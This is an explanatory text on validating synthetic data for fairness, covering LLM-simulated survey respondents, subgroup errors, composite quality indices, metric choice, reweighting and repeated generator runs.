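Researchers now use language models to answer surveys in place of people, and they often check the results by comparing overall averages. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that a population average can be right while the figure for every subgroup is wrong. Suppose 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men support a policy, and the population is half female. If 50 percent of each sex support it in the synthetic data, the overall figure is right, but the figure for each sex is off by 10 points.

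They suggest several reasons why this could happen. A model may have learned the national figure from published polls without learning how groups differ. Its training data may have included little text by or about some groups, such as older people and people with low incomes. Models trained to be helpful are also poor at imitating someone who doesn't understand an option or can't manage an application, so they may overestimate how many people in some groups would take up an offer.

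Kutzner and colleagues propose a framework without testing it, but *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) provides data on group differences. In one of its experiments, eleven language models answered 63 questions about economic inequality on behalf of 1,000 members of a Pew Research Center panel. Each model received each person's demographic record and eight of their other answers. The researchers then examined 1,281 group differences that were at least 5 percentage points in the real answers and clearly larger than chance.

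The models missed 55 percent of these differences, and the typical synthetic difference was about a fifth as large as the real one. A statistical model fitted to people's answers missed only 19 percent using the same information. The models' answers also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models put atheists above Catholics.

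An average error can improve while some conclusions get worse. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the demographic records reduced its average error on group differences by 1.9 points, yet the model reversed 104 more differences than it did without them. If ten true differences of 20 points are all estimated as 0, for example, the average error is 20 points and none is reversed. If eight are estimated as 10 and two as −10, the average error falls to 14 points, but two differences now point the wrong way. The models' overall estimates were also poor, so a correct average was not hiding the errors for groups.

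Reporting several summaries together makes such problems easier to see. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used social-media posts to create artificial people who answered surveys. For each demographic group, they measured how far the synthetic answers would have to shift to match the real ones. They reported the average error, the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups, and each group's error minus the natural variation among its real members. The last measure matters because a group with divided opinions is harder to imitate than one that mostly agrees.

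The newer method narrowed the largest gap in four of five demographic categories compared with an earlier method, including from 0.22 to 0.17 for gender and from 0.28 to 0.25 for income. A gap can narrow because the worst-matched group improved or because the best-matched one got worse. The average error also fell, which makes the first explanation more likely.

To limit the number of groups, Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing them before looking at the synthetic data, based on the decision at stake. If an electricity company is testing a tariff for charging cars, access to a private charging point is probably more informative than age or sex. They would then combine only the two or three most important attributes, where the sample is large enough, and report the worst group's result alongside the average. A group with 30 real respondents can't support a strong conclusion either way,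 since the margin of error for a figure near 50 percent is about 18 points.

### How composite indices set their weights

Combining several metrics adds the problem of deciding how much each one counts. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, compared five generators on three education datasets. They trained models on the synthetic records, tested them on real students and calculated

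fairness = (3 − |ABROCA| − |ERD| − |TPRD|) ÷ 3.

ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. ERD is the difference between the groups' error rates, and TPRD is the difference between their true positive rates. The score weights the three measures equally, and a score of 1 means no gap on any of them. Nagesh and colleagues use the same formula for their synthetic hospital records.

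Equal weights let a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another. Three gaps of 0.10 give a score of 0.90, but so do gaps of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.27. If the 0.27 is the difference in true positive rates, the model with that gap misses a much larger share of real cases in one group than in the other.

The formula also covers only predictions. It has no term for a group's share of the records or the group's pattern over time, so it does not directly measure the large rise in Black patients' share in Nagesh and colleagues' data.

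Liu and colleagues scored privacy separately from this index and plotted the generators on both scores, which showed trade-offs that a combined score would have hidden. On the smallest dataset, the generator ADSGAN scored 0.95 for fairness but only 0.62 for privacy, while PATEGAN had the lowest fairness score and the highest privacy score. The privacy score combines four measures, each scaled by its highest observed value, so adding a generator to the comparison can change the other generators' scores.

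In the earlier index by Belgodere and colleagues, the people responsible for the application choose the weights. It combines scores from 0 to 1 for resemblance, privacy, usefulness for prediction, fairness and robustness (how well predictions withstand small, deliberate changes to the input). If a file's scores are s₁ to s₅ and the weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1, the index is

exp(w₁ ln s₁ + w₂ ln s₂ + … + w₅ ln s₅).

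This is a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes a low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 1.0 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.45, so they rank above a pair of 0.55s by ordinary average but below it by geometric mean.

Belgodere and colleagues tried ten sets of weights on synthetic time series from MIMIC-III. The table compares two of the 16 versions of their generator. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

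| | Resemblance | Privacy | Usefulness | Fairness | Robustness | Index, equal weights | Index, usefulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Second version | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The first version ranked eighth with equal weights and first when only usefulness counted. Both rankings are correct for their weights, but a developer who chose the weights after seeing the scores could advertise whichever ranking looked better. Here too, the fairness score depends only on predictions, and the version with the highest fairness score, 0.83, had the lowest usefulness score, 0.22.

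Combining log disparity and time-series disparity into one number would raise the same problem. Generator A scores better than generator B on a weighted average of the two metrics' absolute values if log disparity gets more than about 30 percent of the weight, and worse if it gets less.

An index can still be reliable as a broad summary. In their 2024 study of nine lung cancer trials, Benedum and colleagues also compared log disparity with two overall indices, using the records of 50,263 patients. One index, GIST, considers only the eligibility criteria. The other considers further clinical and demographic information and uses propensity scores, which estimate how likely someone with given characteristics is to belong to one group rather than another. The correlation between the two indices was −0.90, presumably negative because a high value means good representation on one and poor representation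 on the other. The two therefore largely agreed about which trials were more representative, though with only nine trials, the true correlation could be much weaker.

Log disparity measured the size of the imbalance for particular characteristics such as age, race and gender, which neither index could do. A sponsor would need that detail to decide which eligibility rule to relax. The study concerns clinical trials, so it doesn't test whether two overall indices would agree as closely on synthetic data.

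A single number is easiest to defend inside training, where a developer must compare thousands of small adjustments and can set the weights for a known purpose. But training can't correct an error that the number doesn't measure. A penalty based only on the separate shares of each sex and age group would be 0 for the file with cells of 35, 15, 15 and 35 percent, so it would not push the generator to change. Adding the four cells to the penalty would address the error in this example.

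A developer can also set limits for some aims instead of weighting them. For instance, training could maximize overall resemblance while requiring every chosen group to score at least 0.70. That rule would reject Files 1 and 3 in the earlier table and accept File 2. The developer would still rank the files that passed by overall resemblance, but better data for the majority could no longer make up for bad data about a small group.

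## How to choose metrics for a given use

A data holder can avoid most conflicts between metrics by deciding what the synthetic data are for before generating them. The first four steps below come before generation so that the results can't influence those choices.

1. Name the use.
2. Choose the reference data that suit it.
3. List the subgroups to check.
4. Decide which failures will block release.
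5. Compare each subgroup's share with its share of the reference data, and give a margin of error.
6. Compare the patterns within each subgroup.
7. If the use involves a prediction or an estimate, try it on the synthetic data and check the result for each subgroup.

### Decisions to make before generating the data

Choosing metrics starts with the use, because the use determines which errors do harm. *Evaluating Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Health Data*, Australian guidance from Digital Health CRC for people who approve releases, advises against calling a synthetic file "high utility" without naming the tasks tested.

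Experts disagree about how narrow the use has to be. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, argue that when users need reliable answers, synthetic data suit only a narrow set of analyses chosen in advance. If a synthetic dataset gives accurate enough answers to too many questions, an attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct the real records. No generator can therefore guarantee both privacy and accuracy for every analysis. An example of a narrow use is the 2020 US census, where the Census Bureau's method protects the accuracy of selected statistics, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts. For open-ended research, Kulynych and colleagues recommend alternatives such as secure access to the real records.

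Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, are more optimistic because, in their experience, generators capture many of the patterns needed for typical analyses, even if nobody has specified the analysis. In their example of 90,514 COVID-19 cases from Ontario, a model that predicted death had an AUROC of 0.940 when trained on synthetic data and 0.945 when trained on real data. Both positions can be right, because Pilgram and El Emam are describing typical results, not guarantees. But a good result for all patients is weak evidence about a small group, so a data holder concerned with fairness has more reason to specify how the data will be used.

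Kulynych and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a data holder who knows exactly which analysis people want could run it on the real data and publish the answer. For a single death rate, that is the better solution. A synthetic file makes more sense for a team that needs to develop and debug a model, where the general task is known but the details aren't.

The use also determines what the synthetic data should be compared with. Someone studying how a hospital treated its patients should compare them with the source data, while someone planning a service should compare them with figures for the population served. The use also helps determine which subgroups to check, starting with those an error would harm most. Some subgroups will have too few real records for any test to be informative, and the data holder should name them in the release rather than leave them out.

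The holder also has to decide which failures matter before seeing the scores, because a bad score is easy to excuse afterwards. The *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, recommends setting objectives and benchmarks before generation but lets organisations adjust them afterwards. An adjustment may be reasonable, but the holder should publish the original benchmark too.

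Pilgram and El Emam note that experts haven't yet agreed on standard benchmarks, so how much error is acceptable has to depend on the decision the data will inform. Suppose a health service will fund a clinic for a group if at least 12 percent of its members have a condition, and the real figure is 14 percent. An error of one percentage point wouldn't change the decision, but an underestimate of three points would deny the group a clinic.

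Digital Health CRC's sample form for release committees has three outcomes: approved, approved with conditions and not approved. Conditional approval suits faults that users can correct. For example, a committee could approve a file with the wrong group shares on condition that the data holder supplies weights to correct them. It could reject a file if the intended use depends on a false pattern in the data.

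### Checking shares and patterns

For shares, a margin of error is more informative than a test that the group passes or fails. If the reference share is fixed and the synthetic file has n records, a of them from the subgroup, the standard error of the log disparity is about

√[1/a + 1/(n − a)].

The earlier subgroup has 50 of 10,000 real records and 38 of 10,000 synthetic ones. Its log disparity is −0.28 with a standard error of 0.16, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.04. This means the generator's odds for this group could be from 0.55 to 1.04 times the real odds. Although the difference was not significant in the earlier test, the generator could be losing nearly half the group, so the holder should draw more records before deciding.

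*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends two simple checks that distinguish errors in the groups' shares from errors in the outcomes within groups. The coverage gap is the total variation distance between the groups' real and synthetic shares. The conditional shift is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic outcomes within each group, averaged over the groups. In the invented diabetes file, where the minority's rate is 10 percent instead of 30, the coverage gap is 0 and the conditional shift is (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10. With ten groups and the same error in only one, the conditional shift would be 0.02, so the holder should also list each group's distance.

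For patterns over time, the right resemblance score depends on what the user wants to know:

| What the user needs | Suitable score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| How high the values are | Root mean square error | Small errors that reverse a trend |
| The shape of the changes | Correlation | Errors in level or scale |
| When values rise and fall | Directional symmetry | The size of each change |
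| How common each value is, with no time order | Total variation distance | How far apart two values are |

A hospital that wants to know how many beds older patients will need should use root mean square error, because correlation would miss figures that are always 20 percent too low. Correlation suits a researcher better when the question is whether asthma attacks peak in the same season for two groups, since the exact number of attacks doesn't affect the answer.

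Directional symmetry suits questions such as whether blood pressure is falling, but only in long series, where one mismatch barely changes the ratio (by about one percent with 100 steps).

Total variation distance works for tables without dates, such as a list of diagnoses. For numerical columns, it doesn't measure how far off the wrong values are. Moving a tenth of the patients from seven to eight hours of sleep gives the same distance as moving them from seven to twelve. If the size of the error matters, the holder should compare averages too.

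For any score, the holder should report each group's value beside the ratio and set a minimum for both. A simple rule might require a correlation of at least 0.8 for every group and a ratio of at least 0.9 between groups. A file with a correlation of 0.5 for every group would have a ratio of 1 but still fail this rule because the correlations are too low. If a group is small or its real pattern is nearly flat, the holder can set the minimum by comparing resampled real data, as described earlier.

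### Testing the intended task

For a predictive model, the holder compares how well versions trained on real and synthetic data perform for each group. Pilgram and El Emam explain how this comparison helps locate a fault. If the model trained on real data works well and the one trained on synthetic data doesn't, the generator has lost something important. If both work badly, the real training data aren't suitable for the task, and a better generator won't help. Either problem can affect one group and not another.

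The fairness measure should also fit the use. If the greatest harm is missing a sick person, the holder should compare true positive rates. If a positive prediction leads to a risky procedure, precision (the fraction of flagged people who have the condition) may matter more.

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, found that the choice can change which generator looks best. They ran five generators 150 times each on two health datasets. In the diabetes data, which cover 1,879 patients, TVAE came closest to equalized odds between Asian patients and other groups. BayesBoost, which deliberately produces extra records of under-represented groups, came closest to equal precision. (TVAE is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them.)

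The same study shows why testing prediction accuracy can't replace checking each group's share of the data. The TVAE file that Alattal and colleagues plotted for the diabetes data contained no Asian patients. Yet random forests trained on TVAE's data were 84 percent accurate on average, compared with 91 percent for real data. The models presumably learned patterns from other groups that also applied to Asian patients. Someone who saw only the prediction results wouldn't know that this file was useless for studying Asian patients. However, the plot shows one randomly chosen file, and the prediction scores are averages over all the runs, so other files may have included Asian patients.

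Pilgram and El Emam's checks for an estimate, such as a disease rate or a drug's effect, include whether the synthetic estimate falls inside the real estimate's 95 percent confidence interval. This check is too lenient for small groups. If 30 percent of 50 real patients have a condition, the interval runs from about 17 to 43 percent, so a synthetic rate of 18 percent passes. With 5,000 real patients, the interval is 28.7 to 31.3 percent, so the same synthetic rate fails. A fixed tolerance based on how the data will be used treats the groups more equally, although the small group's real rate remains uncertain.

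### What weighting can repair

Generator B from the earlier example gives a subgroup 6 percent of the records instead of 10 percent. Dividing real shares by synthetic shares gives the weights:

subgroup: 0.10 ÷ 0.06 = 1.67

everyone else: 0.90 ÷ 0.94 = 0.96.

In a file of 10,000 records, the subgroup's 600 records then count as 1,000 and the other 9,400 count as 9,000.

Unequal weights make estimates less stable. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is

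(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

B's effective sample size is 10,000² ÷ 10,284, or about 9,720, so an overall average is roughly as precise as one from 9,720 equally weighted records. This is a small loss of precision. If only 1 percent of B's records came from the subgroup, each of those records would have a weight of 10 and the effective sample size would fall to 5,500.

Weighting doesn't make results about the subgroup itself more precise. They still depend on 600 records instead of 1,000, which makes the standard error 29 percent larger. For a condition that affects 30 percent of the subgroup, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.4.

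A holder who still has the generator can generate more records from the subgroup. Adding 444 of them to B's file would raise the subgroup's share to 10 percent. Some generators can produce records for a chosen subgroup. With others, the holder has to generate about 7,400 records, keep the 444 or so that belong to the subgroup and discard the rest.

Extra synthetic records add no information about real people. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies in which adding synthetic records made from the same training data worked about as well as, or only modestly better than, simple methods such as repeating existing records. Pilgram and El Emam describe a test on four health datasets from which researchers had removed some minority patients. Synthetic replacements kept predictions accurate for minority groups when the shortage was small or moderate, but not consistently when it was severe.

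Information from elsewhere can help more. Kulynych and colleagues describe medical-image research in which the classifier became more consistent across groups when the generator also learned from unlabelled images taken where the classifier would be used. But to check whether this has worked, the holder needs real, labelled records from the people the model will serve. A few hundred may be enough for testing, even when training would require thousands.

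The holder needs a better generator than A, perhaps a more flexible one or one fitted to the subgroup separately, because neither weights nor extra records will correct A's wrong pattern.

Such changes can have side effects, so the holder has to repeat the tests. In the census experiment by Andrey and colleagues, fitting separate models with the most flexible version of GreedyBayes reduced the loss of AUROC for every group, including from 4.02 to 1.94 points for Black men. With PrivBayes, a similar method that adds privacy noise, separate models reduced the loss for white men from 1.53 to 0.85 points but raised it for Black men from 2.18 to 3.41, even under weak privacy protection.

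### How the use changes the choice between generators

Suppose a data holder has only two generators, A and B. Generator A produces the correct share of subgroup records but reproduces the subgroup's pattern poorly (a correlation of 0.5). Generator B reproduces the pattern well (0.98) but produces too few subgroup records.

If the aim is to estimate how common a condition is, A may be the better choice. Suppose the condition affects 30 percent of the subgroup and 10 percent of everyone else, or 12 percent overall. If both generators reproduce the rates within each group, A's file gives an overall rate of 12 percent, and B's gives 11.2 percent, or 12 percent with weights. A is then more convenient, especially if some users will ignore the weights.

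But a correlation of 0.5 doesn't show whether A's rate for the subgroup is right, so the holder has to check that directly. If the rate is 20 percent instead of 30, A's overall figure is 11 percent, and a service planned for the subgroup would be a third too small. Weighted B would then be better, provided B's rates are right.

B is the more promising choice for training a model that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The model has to learn which changes come before a crisis, and it may learn the wrong ones for the subgroup from A's file. The holder can increase the subgroup's influence in training with weights or extra records. But B's high correlation is only a reason to try it first, because an average curve can look right when individual patients' histories are wrong. If a model trained on A's data detects more crises among real members of the subgroup, without more false alarms,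 A is the better choice, because the model evidently didn't need the pattern that A gets wrong.

B is also the better starting point for teaching clinicians. A teacher might choose 20 patients for a class to discuss, so 600 subgroup records are plenty and the group's share of the data hardly matters. A's records could give students a false idea of how a disease develops in the subgroup. Since students read individual records, clinicians should first check a sample from each group for impossible or stereotyped cases. If the lesson is about who comes to the hospital, the shares do matter, and the teacher would need to sample B's records in the right proportions.

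Neither metric matters much for some uses of synthetic data, such as software testing. For testing, PDPC advises organisations to focus on formats, permitted values and categories rather than statistical resemblance. Either A or B would be suitable, as long as the file includes every category that the software must handle.

### Repeating the test over several runs

Most generators involve chance, so fitting one twice to the same source data can give different results. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the source, but 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 percent of the synthetic records in five fits of a generator. The log disparities are −0.55, −0.25, −0.12, 0 and 0.20. The group would look highly under-represented, adequately represented or over-represented, depending on which run the holder tested.

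Drawing several files from one fitted model doesn't measure this variation. In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), ten synthetic files came from the same fitted models and the same pool of candidate records. Their average errors ranged only from 0.0274 to 0.0287, but the paper notes that the experiment leaves out variation from refitting.

*A Comparative Study of Fidelity Metric Variability in Synthetic Tabular Data* (Ullah, 2026) measured how much resemblance scores varied across repeated runs of six generators on three datasets. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 records usually made the scores more stable. Among the private generators, AIM's scores generally varied less than PrivBayes's. The study scored single columns across everyone in the data, but scores for a subgroup of 500 within a larger file may be similarly unstable.

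Results can vary enough between runs to change a conclusion about fairness. In the experiments by Golob and colleagues, this variation was about as large as the effects of the fairness corrections, so a single run could have made a useless correction look effective.

Pilgram and El Emam recommend generating ten synthetic datasets for estimates with confidence intervals. The analyst averages the ten estimates and includes the differences between them in the margin of error. The number comes from *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024), which tested logistic regression on three datasets and found little improvement after ten. Ten is a reasonable starting point for fairness metrics too, but small groups may need more.

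A data holder who is choosing a generator should report the average and range of each fairness metric over several fits. Someone who has already chosen a generator and is about to release a file should test that file, since its users will receive only that one.

Under differential privacy, each new fit to the real records adds to the total privacy loss. Ten files from separate fits, each with ε = 1, have a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 10 under the basic rule, which sums the ε values. Drawing more records from a model that is already fitted adds no privacy loss.

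### Current practice and official guidance

Many researchers still skip these checks. Zhang and colleagues audited studies of seven methods that use language models to generate tables. The studies evaluated fairness only for the two methods designed to reduce bias, not for the five general-purpose ones. None fully evaluated how well the data covered rare kinds of record. Zhang and colleagues chose the studies to represent different methods, so the figures aren't an estimate for the whole field.

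Repeated runs are also less common than they should be. *Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport* cites several studies that reported their synthetic data as accurate after evaluating only one or two files, which it says is too few to assess a generator.

Official and expert guidance varies in how much it addresses groups. Digital Health CRC's guidance is the most demanding. It recommends reporting every measure of resemblance both overall and for important clinical or demographic groups, and it rejects a single quality score. It also describes poor representation of subpopulations as the most common failure, but gives no figures.

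PDPC's guide, revised in July 2026, lists measures such as similar distributions, similar correlations and predictive accuracy, but none that compares subgroups. An organisation could complete the guide's quality checklist and still release the diabetes file that misses two-thirds of the minority's cases. GovTech's *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, also from Singapore, however, recommends checking how well the data represent different subgroups as well as overall scores.

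*Guiding principles for the provision of synthetic data* (Oliver, 2026) sets out a process for planning, creating, validating and releasing a synthetic file. It focuses initially on data that carry little privacy risk and typically resemble the source only loosely. Such a file can help researchers write code while they wait for access to the real records. Detailed fairness tests would add little for this use, but the data holder should warn users not to draw conclusions about any group.

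Digital Health CRC also recommends a written statement that stays with the file and lists its intended uses, the tests, the results and the known limitations. A holder could make the fairness results usable by adding each subgroup's real share, the weights, every group's scores and the names of the groups too small to test.
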